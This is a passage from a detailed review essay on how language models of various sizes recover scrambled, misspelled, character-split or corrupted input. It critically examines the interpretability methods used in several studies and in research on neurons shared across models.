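In the 70B model, the score for heavily scrambled words rises, levels off and then falls in the late layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models treat such words as unrelated to the original and disregard them instead of matching them to a familiar word. If that were right, size would change the way a model handles bad misspellings as well as how well it handles them.

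In their analysis of attention, though, they describe the decline as slight and place it in the last two of 80 layers. The two small models have far fewer layers (the 1B model has 16), so each layer does a larger share of the processing. A similar decline at the end of a small model could be hidden within a single layer that still raises the score overall.

A simpler explanation is that the last layers are preparing the next token. A model might predict "with" after "relationship", but a correction, another misspelling or more of the same odd string after "relatinioshp". If a model predicts these continuations more precisely, its vectors for the two spellings would differ more, even if it had recognised and used the word 40 layers earlier. This fits a decline in the last layers, which only refine the prediction in the four-stage account of Lad and colleagues.

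The attention measurements also fit poorly with the idea that the model disregards the word. In the last layers of the 70B model, attention from the word's last piece to the word's own pieces rises sharply. This does not prove that the model uses those pieces, but attention would be unlikely to rise if the model were disregarding the word. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model is devoting its resources to other aspects of the text, which is possible but adds little to the observation.

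The evidence for the claim includes only one large model, which comes from a different release (Llama 3.3) than the small ones (Llama 3.2). The published version adds Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues call the results consistent, but they do not discuss whether the 32B model shows the same decline, as it would be expected to if size is the cause.

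Asking the 70B model to write out the intended word would be a more direct test. If it can restore "relationship" at least as often as the 3B model, it has not ignored the word, whatever the cosine similarity in the last two layers. The experiments do not include this test.

### Heads that attend to a word's own pieces

To find out how the pieces come together, Wang and colleagues measured how much attention the last piece of a word pays to all the pieces of that word, itself included:

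AttentionSelf = sum over heads h, sum over pieces t, of Aₕ(last piece, t)

Aₕ(last piece, t) is the weight that head h gives to piece t when the model processes the last piece. At every layer of all three models, the total of these weights is higher for more heavily scrambled words. In the 1B and 3B models, the total rises and falls repeatedly across the layers. In the 70B model, it does the same in the first half of the layers, then stays low for a long stretch.

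They then plotted the same quantity for each head as a heat map and called the heads that stood out form-sensitive. In the 1B model, heads 14, 24 and 25 of the last layer attend to the word's own pieces whether or not its letters are in order, while heads 2 and 3 of the first layer do so only when the word is scrambled. The subword-merging head that *Tracing Typos in LLMs* ablated is also in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, so it may be head 2 or head 3, but nobody seems to have checked.

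More form-sensitive heads stand out as scrambling increases, but they occur in much the same places. The 3B and 70B models have such heads too. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for calling a head form-sensitive and do not count them, so it is unknown whether larger models have more of these heads or a smaller share of them. Summed attention doesn't show this either, because a model with more heads has more terms in the sum.

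Part of the rise with scrambling is probably an artefact of tokenisation, because an intact word in these experiments is one token and a scrambled word is several. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 40 tokens, regardless of spelling, gives 1/40 of its attention to an intact word and 4/40 to a word in four pieces. It therefore appears four times as sensitive to the scrambled word. Heavier scrambling probably produces more pieces and raises this figure further. The split control of Tsuji and colleagues would have separated the effect of token count from that of scrambling.

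Wang and colleagues did not ablate these heads to measure what they contribute, so "form-sensitive" describes only where the heads attend. They computed the reconstruction score at six points inside each layer of the 1B model. The attention heads' outputs brought the scrambled word closer to the original, while the MLPs' raw outputs often lowered the score slightly. They conclude that MLPs can't merge pieces into words, since an MLP handles each position on its own.

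The conclusion about MLPs does not follow from the lower score. The embedding of an intact word already identifies it, so an MLP has nothing to repair. For a scrambled word, an MLP that helped with the repair would have to add something that it does not add for the intact word. That addition would lower the similarity between its outputs in the two cases. Busigin and Pinter's results in Llama2-7B, where attention and the MLP both help join pieces, suggest that MLPs do take part in the repair.

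### Correct spelling, one character at a time

A cosine similarity shows that two vectors are alike, but not which word a vector represents. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to read the word itself out of the network. They fed the models correctly spelled text with every character as a separate token, so "What is natural gas?" became "W", "h", "a", "t" and so on.

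Models never see ordinary text split this way during their main training, yet some still handle it well. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues found across 20 benchmarks that instruction-tuned models kept up to 90.8 per cent of their performance when reading text split into single characters, and up to 93.4 per cent when reading text split at random. Stronger models tended to keep more of their performance.

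To decode a word, Yang and colleagues take the vector at a character's position after some layer and multiply it by the output embedding matrix. The model itself uses this matrix only at the end, to turn its last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying it earlier shows which tokens the vector already resembles. They keep the five highest-scoring tokens at each position and pool them over the whole text:

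recovery score at a layer = |T ∩ P| / |T|

T is the set of distinct tokens that normally make up the text, and P is the pool. If the vectors for the characters of "natural gas" yield the token for "natural" somewhere in the sequence but never the one for "gas", the score is one half.

A question of 100 characters contributes up to 500 guesses to the pool, and common words such as "the" may appear among them by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a word only if they could decode it at one of its own characters. The scores were slightly lower but changed across the layers in the same way.

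The tests covered three instruction-tuned models and four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, most words became decodable within the early layers and remained so through the last layer. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about a quarter of the words became decodable early, and the share then rose steeply in the middle to late layers. These patterns hardly differed between question sets, or when words were split into random pieces instead of single characters.

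At each model's best layer, the recovery score was 96 or 97 per cent for Gemma, 59 to 76 for Qwen and 58 to 74 for Llama. Qwen and Llama scored almost the same, but Qwen lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy when reading single characters, while Llama lost 31 to 36. The recovery score, which measures how many words can eventually be decoded, is therefore a poor guide to how well a model answers.

The mismatch is clearer for long words. For tokens of five or more characters, the best score was 0.82 in Gemma, 0.72 in Llama and only 0.39 in Qwen. Qwen still answered nearly as well as it did with normal text. Either it represents many long words in a form the output matrix does not pick up, or it can answer these questions without recovering all of them.

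### Taking the recovered word away again

A word could be readable from a vector without the model using it. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the word from the vectors:

h ← h − (h · w) w

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one of the word's characters, and w is the word's row in the output embedding matrix. If w has length 1, the formula removes exactly the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. The printed formula does not rescale w, so it would remove too much if w were longer and too little if w were shorter. They applied the change from a chosen layer to the last one, and only at the word's characters.

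When the removal began in the early layers, accuracy fell substantially in all three models. The later it began, the smaller the loss, until removing the words made almost no difference. In Qwen and Llama, early removal greatly reduced accuracy even though only about a quarter of the words were decodable by then, while removal after the second, steeper stage had very little effect. Yang and colleagues, who plot these losses but don't list the values, infer that the model needs the words recovered early and that the later ones are largely redundant.

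The evidence that late recovery is redundant is fairly good, because the recovered words are present in the late layers and removing them has little effect. The evidence that early recovery matters is weaker. A removal that starts early continues through all the later layers, so it changes more vectors, and almost any harmful change would do more damage the earlier it starts. Removing the words from a few layers at a time would show which layers matter. The March 2026 preprint also compares starting layers only with each other. Removing an unrelated word from the same positions would show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the vectors at all.

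A second intervention also supports this account. Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the characters of a word, leaving all other attention intact. This lowered accuracy considerably when applied from the early layers onwards, but much less when applied only in the later layers. Blocking this attention in just the first five layers lowered the recovery score in every model.

When the model received a question about the capital of France one character at a time, it gave "Paris" a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 18 per cent, followed by "Rome" at 17, "Berlin" at 12 and "Madrid" at 7. The model evidently still processed the question as one about a capital, but had largely lost the information about which country. This is a single example, chosen for illustration, but it is what one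 would expect if the characters of a word have to exchange information before the model can use the word.

### More words recovered early in larger models

In the main experiments, the model with early recovery is also the largest and the 3B Llama model is the smallest, so the difference between them could be due to size, family or both. Yang and colleagues therefore added smaller Gemma and Qwen models, and Mistral 7B. The table gives per cent accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer fell.

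| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | Loss in points | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 89.6 | 65.1 | 24.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.3 | 85.6 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 35.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5 | 25.1 | 58.4 | 15.1 |

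Within Qwen and Gemma, the larger models lose far less, whether the loss is measured in points, as a relative drop or in odds. Their scores on normal text differ by at most ten points, so dividing by a higher clean score can't explain the trend. With keyboard typos, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues' models often lost about as many points at every size.

The course of recovery varies with model size, as accuracy does. Yang and colleagues found weaker early recovery in the smaller models of both families. They checked whether the embeddings could explain this. Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, which could make early vectors easier to decode. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models share the matrix and the 7B model does not, yet the 7B model has the strongest early recovery of the three. The number of layers doesn't explain the difference between the 1.5B and 7B models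 either, because both have 28.

The Llama curves from Wang and colleagues are compatible with this trend. In the 1B and 3B models, similarity to the original word keeps rising until the last layer, while in the 70B model it levels off well before the end. If the word is complete where the curve levels off, the large model completes it at a smaller fraction of its depth, though not necessarily in fewer layers. A fifth of an 80-layer model is 16 layers, which is the entire depth of Llama 3.2 1B.

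It is less certain that early recovery explains why larger models cope better. The trend is based on five models in two families, and larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways that could help, such as answering with a wider margin. The interventions show that recovery matters within a model, but Yang and colleagues describe them for only one size per family.

Activation patching could test the link between size and early recovery. This would mean running Gemma 2B on normal text, copying each word's vector after an early layer, and inserting it at the word's last character in the single-character run. If accuracy rose from 53 per cent to nearly 87, slow recovery would account for most of the small model's lost accuracy, whereas little change would point to another cause.

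Other differences follow family more than size. Llama 3B loses more than five times as many points as Qwen 3B. Mistral 7B scores at about the level of guessing among four answers, while Qwen 7B loses almost nothing, although Yang and colleagues describe their recovery curves as broadly similar. Mistral differs in that each layer attends to only a limited stretch of the preceding text, but they found no sign that this helps recovery. They could not trace the differences between families to any one design feature. A model can evidently recover words and still fail to answer correctly, perhaps because it cannot use them or handle so long a sequence of tokens.

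The shape of the curves also depends on the model family, at least up to 9 billion parameters. Gemma recovers words early, and Qwen has its second, late stage of recovery even at 7 billion. This matches where Tsuji and colleagues found most typo neurons, in the early layers of Gemma and the late layers of Llama and Qwen. The agreement makes it less likely that those positions were only an artefact of how they scored neurons. But if late recovery is largely redundant, as the removal experiments suggest, the late typo neurons in Llama and Qwen may contribute little to the repairs that the answer depends on.

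Model family also matters in the opposite task, spelling out a word that the model received as one token. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained classifiers to predict the next letter from the vectors at each layer of four models with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy jumped at a certain depth in each model, a little before the midpoint in Llama 3 8B and later in Gemma 7B, so a Gemma model does not do every task involving letters at an early layer. The paper does not compare model sizes because models of around 3 billion parameters spelled too poorly in preliminary trials to be worth analysing.

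Hiraoka and Inui also found that a token's embedding holds little information about its later letters. In three of the four models, a classifier could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80 per cent of the time, but accuracy declined with each later letter. The scrambling experiments always kept the first letter in place. If models rely heavily on that letter to rebuild a word, typos at the start may be harder to repair than the Llama results suggest.

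### How much the rest of the sentence helps

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that models use the wider context to repair typos. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, removing the context made almost no difference. The two claims seem contradictory but rest on very different evidence.

Tsuji and colleagues inferred the role of context from the position of the typo neurons and the spread of attention, without removing any context. Wang and colleagues' method is stronger on this point because they changed the context and measured the result.

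However, their result covers only easy cases. A word of ten or more letters can nearly always be identified on its own if all its letters are present and the first and last are in place. Hardly any English word other than "relationship" fits "relatinioshp", so context isn't needed to identify it. Context would matter for "form", which is both a word and a scrambled "from", or for a typo of "young" that is equally close to "your". The scores are also averages over thousands of words, so a few ambiguous ones would not noticeably change them.

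The measurement also comes too early in the sentence to capture all the effects of context. At the last piece of "relatinioshp", the model has read only the text up to that point. Deleting "with the dictator" after the word therefore can't change the score, although a model might use those words later to work out what an unclear word meant. In the dictionary task of Tsuji and colleagues, the model answers after the whole definition, when "swan" is available to help with "youneg". A model could thus form its first interpretation from the letters alone and still use context for the answer.

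Wang and colleagues also do not specify whether the original word's vector comes from the full sentence or from the same sentence with the other words blanked out. If both vectors come from the blanked sentence, a high score without context means only that the vectors for "relatinioshp" and "relationship" are similar when neither includes meaning from the rest of the sentence.

Moffett and Dhingra (2025) report in *Close or Cloze?* that open models better at recovering altered words in isolation also tend to be better at recovering them in context. This fits the idea that models rely mostly on the letters, but context could still help, since a surrounding sentence that raised every model's score by ten points would not change the correlation.

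Wang and colleagues contrast the models with human readers, who earlier research suggests use context when a word's form is not enough. They did not test people on the same sentences. People reading ordinary text can also look ahead to later words, which the models could not do at the point of measurement.

In these experiments, the role of context does not change with model size. The curves for different amounts of context are almost identical at 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models might still use context better when the letters alone are ambiguous. Placing short words such as "form" and "from" after a phrase that makes clear which one is meant would test this.

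## How models from 1 to 32 billion parameters recover from corrupted prompts

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters handle prompts with scrambled, deleted or replaced words, or with irrelevant extra sentences. A scrambled word still contains all its letters, but a model can recover a deleted word only from the rest of the prompt. Garg and Beck traced where in the network the damage matters and tried to predict which prompts a model would get wrong. Their results are weak evidence about the effect of size because the five models come from different families or generations. They ablated attention heads only in a model with 4 million parameters.

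### Number sequences and damaged questions

Garg and Beck studied a simpler version of the problem by training two small transformers to continue number sequences such as 12787, 12757, 12727. One has 4 layers and 1.75 million parameters, and the other has 10 layers and 4.01 million. Both have eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. In some sequences the step is constant, while in others it alternates between adding and subtracting or grows by one each time. The training sequences contained no errors, but for the tests they overwrote 10 to 90 per cent of the numbers with zeros or wrong values, never changing the last number.

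The 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly 95 per cent of the time with 10 per cent of the numbers replaced by zeros. Its accuracy fell to 67 per cent with 30 per cent replaced, and to 23 per cent with half replaced.

Garg and Beck call this ability spontaneous context restoration, because the training data contained no damaged sequences. But the model may not restore anything. If the step is constant, the last two numbers are enough to predict the next one. A model that used only those two would be right about 90 per cent of the time at the lowest corruption rate, because the second-to-last number usually survives. The 10-layer model did better than that, so it must sometimes use earlier numbers. It could get the step from an undamaged part of the sequence without working out the missing number.

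The five pretrained models are Gemma 3 1B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B. They answered up to 500 questions from each of three sets: school science (ARC-Challenge), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and factual questions about a short passage. Garg and Beck damaged the question, and the passage if there was one, but left the answer choices intact. One science question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands, and offers dry palms, wet palms, and palms covered with oil or lotion. At a corruption rate of 50 per cent, the four kinds of damage look like this:

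- deletion: "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?"
- replacement by common function words: "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them"
- misspelling, by shuffling a word's inner letters: "wram his hndas"
- distractors, such as "Dolphins jump water", between the original sentences

Accuracy fell as the corruption rate rose. Deletion and replacement reduced it most, followed by misspelling and then distractors. This order is unsurprising, since distractors remove nothing from the prompt and the misspellings leave all words of up to three letters unchanged. Accuracy fell more on the factual questions than on the other two sets.

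A model's average accuracy can also stay about the same while its individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) warn in *The Illusion of Robustness* that irrelevant context can have this effect.

Garg and Beck describe all their corruptions as label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. But once every word of George's question is deleted, a model can only guess from the four choices. Accuracy with the whole question deleted would be a better baseline than chance, because it includes any advantage a model gets from seeing the choices.

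When words are deleted from a test, some of the accuracy that models keep comes from clues of this kind in the questions, not from recovering the missing words. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all nouns from tests in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They also took sentences from Wikipedia and had two language models, neither of which they tested, write second sentences to go with them. Some of these followed the style of MNLI, a well-known benchmark, and others avoided its typical clues, such as negation in contradictory sentences. Without nouns, each of eight language models kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75 per cent) than on the others (37 to 57 per cent).

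### Where the damage matters at each layer

Garg and Beck used activation patching to find the positions where corruption affects the answer. At each layer of the corrupted run, they overwrote the activations at all corrupted positions with those from the clean run and recorded how the logit of the right answer changed. They then did the same for the intact positions.

The patching effect is the absolute change in the logit, averaged over the overwritten positions. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, it was about 20 times as large at corrupted positions as at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it was larger at the intact positions. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the last position, from which the model predicts the next number. When Garg and Beck excluded this position, the effect at intact positions still became larger than the effect at corrupted ones.

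The pretrained models showed the same order on all three question sets, but the depth of the crossover varied with the task. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery happens in two phases, first at the damaged positions and then at the intact ones, ending at the position that produces the answer.

Much of this pattern would appear in any transformer, whether or not it recovered. Before the first layer, an intact position holds the same token in both runs, so overwriting it changes little. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the last position alone, so overwriting any other position changes nothing. The effect must therefore move from the damaged words to the last position in the layers between. The measure also does not account for the direction of the change, so a patch that lowers the right answer's logit counts as much as one that raises it. Comparing the crossover in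 prompts the model got right with that in prompts it got wrong would show whether the crossover is related to recovery.

The patching results are also less informative about typos than about replaced words. The method requires clean and corrupted prompts to have the same number of tokens, so Garg and Beck excluded deletions, distractors and any misspelled prompt whose token count changed. Typos often split a word into more tokens, as "youneg" does, so the misspelled prompts that remain may be unusually easy to repair.

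### Removing heads from the 10-layer model

To test whether recovery depends on particular attention heads, Garg and Beck disabled four, six or all eight heads in each layer of the 10-layer model in turn. They replaced each disabled head's attention weights with equal weights on the current and all earlier positions, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the input. The table gives percentage accuracy on sequences with zeros, averaged over the ten layers.

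| Numbers replaced by zeros | No heads disabled | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed, even with all eight heads in a layer disabled. The largest drop was 3.7 points, with only four heads disabled. This drop is probably mostly noise, since disabling all eight at the same corruption rate had almost no effect.

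Averaging over layers could hide one layer that matters more than the others. Garg and Beck give standard deviations, but these are about the size expected from scoring each answer as right or wrong, so they do not measure how much the layers differ. The disabled heads also still passed on an average of the earlier positions, unlike the heads that Tsuji and colleagues silenced completely. With one layer disabled, nine others could still do the same job or make up for the loss.

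The paper's summary attributes recovery to the accumulated residual stream rather than to any single specialised head. That is a reasonable reading of the table for the 10-layer model, but this model has no MLPs, was trained only on number sequences and is about 250 times smaller than Gemma 3 1B. Garg and Beck did not remove heads from any of the pretrained models, so their experiment does not show that large language models lack specialised heads for repairing text.

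### Predicting failure after one layer

Predicting when a model will fail on a corrupted prompt would make it possible to request a cleaner version. Garg and Beck trained a linear classifier to predict failure from the first layer's output vector at the last position of the corrupted prompt. Its mean AUC, the measure Lee and Lee used for their typo classifiers, was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, and the averages for the five models ranged from 0.749 to 0.797. Classifiers using other early layers did little better.

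When the classifier flagged the riskiest 10 per cent of prompts, it caught 16 to 33 per cent of all failures, and 58 to 77 per cent of the flagged prompts were failures. That could be useful in practice, but the classifier may not be detecting anything about recovery.

The AUC of 0.78 comes from prompts with all corruption rates mixed together. Heavier damage causes more failures, so a classifier can do well on these prompts by recognising how badly damaged each one is. Garg and Beck explain this problem, and for the number sequences they avoided it by testing each rate separately. In those tests, they predicted success from the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted vectors at the last position, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.95. That method needs the clean input, which a deployed model would not have.

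The classifier may also be detecting hard questions. Garg and Beck count a prompt as repaired if the answer overlaps enough with the correct one, and they do not mention excluding questions that the model gets wrong even without damage. Linear classifiers can predict failure on undamaged prompts too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will work, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes a second baseline that uses only which words the prompt contains. Such a baseline would be especially useful here because, after one layer, the vector at the last position can contain little more than a weighted summary of the prompt's tokens.

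Each question also appears at six corruption rates, always with the same answer choices. If some versions are in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier can learn which questions the model fails. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) prevents this by putting all attempts at a task in the same set. Garg and Beck describe splits balanced by outcome, but not grouped by question.

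They also trained classifiers to tell corrupted prompts from clean ones. On the science questions, these had AUCs of at least 0.95 after the first layer in all five models. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) uses similar classifiers to distinguish models that do not detect noise from models that detect it but cannot suppress it. By that reasoning, a failure to detect the corruption probably does not explain the five models' failures. However, a prompt full of stray function words is easy to recognise, and the models may not use the information the classifiers use.

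### Failed prompts and nonlinearity

Garg and Beck then asked how the answer changes as the vector at the last position moves from its clean value towards its corrupted one. Let h be the clean vector at some layer, e the difference between the corrupted vector and h, and g the function that the rest of the network applies to produce the logit of the answer. For a step of size α, the error of a straight-line prediction is

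r(α) = | g(h + αe) − g(h) − α ∇g · e |

The gradient ∇g gives the slope of g at h. If it predicts that the logit will fall by 2 and the logit falls by 5, the error is 3. An error near zero means the network responds almost linearly to the damage.

The errors were larger for prompts that the model got wrong than for prompts it repaired. In the pretrained models, they were about twice as large at a quarter of the full step and about four times as large at the full step. Garg and Beck also report ratios of 6 to 8 in the final layer. They argue that the growing ratio suggests a more curved response for failed prompts, because a difference in the size of e alone would keep the ratio constant.

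This argument does not work, because the ratio of a failed prompt's error to a repaired prompt's can grow with step size even when the prompts differ only in how far the damage moves them. Suppose the error is d² + d³ for every prompt, where d is the distance moved, and the damage moves a repaired prompt by 1 and a failed prompt by 2. The failed prompt's error is then 4.8 times the repaired one's at a quarter of the full step, and 6 times at the full step. If both errors were purely quadratic, as in the approximation that Garg and Beck use for small steps, the ratio would stay the same at every step size, however much the curvatures differed.

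Some of the difference may also come from how failure is defined. A model usually changes its answer because the original answer's logit has fallen a long way, and predicting a large fall leaves more room for error than predicting a small one. Comparing failed and repaired prompts with equally large falls would better test whether nonlinearity contributes to failure.

### Whether larger models recover more

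Garg and Beck plot the pretrained models' accuracy by corruption rate but do not list the values. The failure classifier's results allow a rough estimate of failure rates. The classifier flags 10 per cent of prompts, so the overall failure rate is 10 per cent times the share of flagged prompts that fail, divided by the share of failures caught. If the published ranges are for the five models, one model failed on about 35 to 47 per cent of corrupted prompts and another on about 17 to 23 per cent. The models evidently differ a good deal, but these figures do not show which model has which failure rate.

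Two other measures are available for each model: the AUC for detecting corruption after the first layer, on the science questions, and the slope of a line relating the linear prediction's error to what Garg and Beck call the residual norm.

| Model | Detecting corruption (AUC) | Error slope, repaired prompts | Error slope, failed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.952 | not given | not given |
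| OLMo 2 7B | 0.969 | 0.064 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.051 | 0.221 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.969 | 0.021 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.966 | 0.049 | 0.188 |

Detection barely varies from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The slopes are lower in the two largest models, but this may not mean that large models respond more linearly to damage, because the slope depends on each model's internal scale. With everything else equal, a model whose vectors were ten times as long would have a slope a tenth as large. Garg and Beck also ran the two largest models in 8-bit precision and the others in 16-bit, so precision changes along with size. These results therefore can't separate a trend with size from the differences in scale and precision.

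Training can greatly change a model's robustness without changing its size. After further training on sequences in which zeros replaced half the numbers, the 10-layer model kept 50 per cent accuracy up to a corruption rate of 90 per cent, whereas before it had done so only up to a rate of 40 per cent. Its accuracy on clean sequences stayed above 99 per cent. Training with 90 per cent of the numbers replaced reduced clean accuracy to 60 per cent. Llama 3 8B also generally became more robust after training on corrupted text, most clearly on the factual questions.

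Comparisons within a model family are better evidence about the effect of size. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested how distractors affected Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Performance generally fell less in larger models, but the improvement was uneven, and the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically. These distractors were much harsher than "Dolphins jump water". Most were longer than 12,000 tokens, and some closely resembled the question.

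Two reasoning models in the same study had nearly equal scores without distractors, 58.4 for Qwen3 4B and 58.8 for Qwen3 30B. Random documents lowered the smaller model's score by 13.2 points and the larger one's by 8.9. With distractors that resembled the question, the losses were 25.7 and 23.8 points, so the larger model's advantage nearly disappeared. (The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it a poor test of size.)

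Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the effect of deleting words on OLMo 3 7B and 32B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on the same data. With nouns deleted, the 7B model kept 68 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and the 32B model kept 70 per cent. On ANLI, which was designed to have fewer clues, they kept 14 and 19 per cent. The 32B model still lost more points on ANLI, roughly 23 compared with 16, because it started about ten points higher.

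## Neurons shared between models: more of them, a smaller share, and more selective

The experiments on typos and damaged prompts started with a task and looked for the parts of a model that help with it. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) instead looked for neurons that recur in models from different developers, which they call Rosetta neurons. They counted these in language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons and were more selective on average. Dravid and colleagues did not remove any neurons, so their results don't show how much a model depends on its Rosetta neurons.

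### Finding the same neuron in two models

Neuron 500 in layer 10 of one model has no connection to neuron 500 in layer 10 of another, so Dravid and colleagues had to identify counterparts by their behaviour. They took about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and ran them through two models of similar size. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between every neuron u in the first model and every neuron v in the second:

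sim(u, v) = average over positions t of [ (uₜ − μᵤ) / σᵤ × (vₜ − μᵥ) / σᵥ ]

Here uₜ and vₜ are the two neurons' activations at position t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations. The result is 1 if the two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Dividing by σ lets a neuron with large activations match one with small activations.

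Two models may split the same text into different tokens. If one tokeniser splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg" and the other into "y", "oun" and "eg", they share no boundary inside the word. Dravid and colleagues would then treat the whole word as one position and average each neuron's activations over it.

Two neurons count as a match only if each is the other's most correlated neuron. Suppose a neuron for French in one model correlates best with a neuron for Romance languages in the other. If the Romance-language neuron correlates better with a neuron for Spanish in the first model, the French neuron has no match.

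Even if all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would find a mutual partner under this rule. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran two controls. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not rise with size. In trained networks, shuffling the text positions of one model left only about 20 to 100 matches. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the growth in matches. But the method sets no minimum correlation, so some Rosetta neurons may be only loosely similar to their partners.

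### Ten times as many, a fifth of the share

The models came from four families: Pythia, OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Qwen 2.5. In every comparison between families, the number of Rosetta neurons R followed a power law:

R = c × N^α

N is the average number of neurons in the two matched models, c is a constant that depends on the model families, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of all neurons as N grows. Their share would stay constant if α were 1.

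The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons grows by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10.5. If the smallest model had 4,000 Rosetta neurons (an invented figure), or 10 per cent of its total, the largest would have about 42,000, or 2.1 per cent.

| Exponent | Growth in the number of Rosetta neurons | Share of all neurons, compared with the small model |
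|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | about a seventh |
| 0.6 | 10 times | about a fifth |
| 0.7 | 15 times | just under a third |

The power law fits the counts closely, with an R² of around 0.99, but each curve has few points: six pairs of models for Pythia and OPT, five for OPT and Qwen, and only three for Pythia and GPT-2. Only one pair, OPT 30B and Qwen 2.5 32B, is above 14 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues also ran a stricter test, counting neurons that recur in three families at once, and found a similar trend, again with only three or four points per curve.

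The exponent may be somewhat too low because every pair was matched on the same amount of text. If the additional Rosetta neurons in large models respond to rarer kinds of text, 10 million tokens may contain too few examples to match them reliably. Dravid and colleagues varied the amount of text for only one pair of language models, with about 7 billion parameters each. The set of matches became more stable as they added text, but we can't tell from one pair whether larger models need more.

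Exponents were in the same range for image models of up to 5 billion parameters. An exception was DINOv3, a family of image models whose developers constrained internal activations during training. Its counts did not rise steadily with size, so the law probably depends on training as well as on the number of neurons.

In their ablation, Tsuji and colleagues removed a fixed share of neurons. If typo neurons also followed a power law with exponent 0.6, the largest Gemma 2 model, with seven times as many neurons as the smallest, would have only about three times as many typo neurons. The ablation would then remove a larger fraction of the typo neurons in the larger model and should do more damage there if nothing else differed, but it did less.

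Neither group checked whether typo neurons are Rosetta neurons. Both studied Qwen 2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so comparing the two sets of neurons would be fairly easy.

### Earlier counts in GPT-2 and OPT

An earlier comparison of two GPT-2 sizes found the opposite trend in the number of shared neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. For each neuron in one model, they used 100 million tokens to find its highest correlation with any neuron in each of four other models. They then subtracted the highest correlation they found after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They called a neuron universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5 across the four models.

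By this definition, 4.16 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small were universal, but only 1.23 per cent in GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters. The number of universal neurons also fell, from about 1,500 to about 1,200. Over almost the same increase in size, the number of matches Dravid and colleagues found between Pythia and GPT-2 rose.

Size may not explain the fall. Pythia 160M is about as large as GPT-2 small, but only 1.26 per cent of its neurons were universal. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer in larger models, but they could not test this because they had no larger models trained from several random starts.

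The two definitions could also produce different trends in the same models. Mutual matching counts every pair of neurons that are each other's best match, however weak their correlation, while a threshold of 0.5 counts only strongly correlated pairs. A larger model could therefore have more mutual matches but fewer strongly correlated pairs. Publishing the correlations of the Rosetta neurons, with the count at several thresholds, would show whether this happens.

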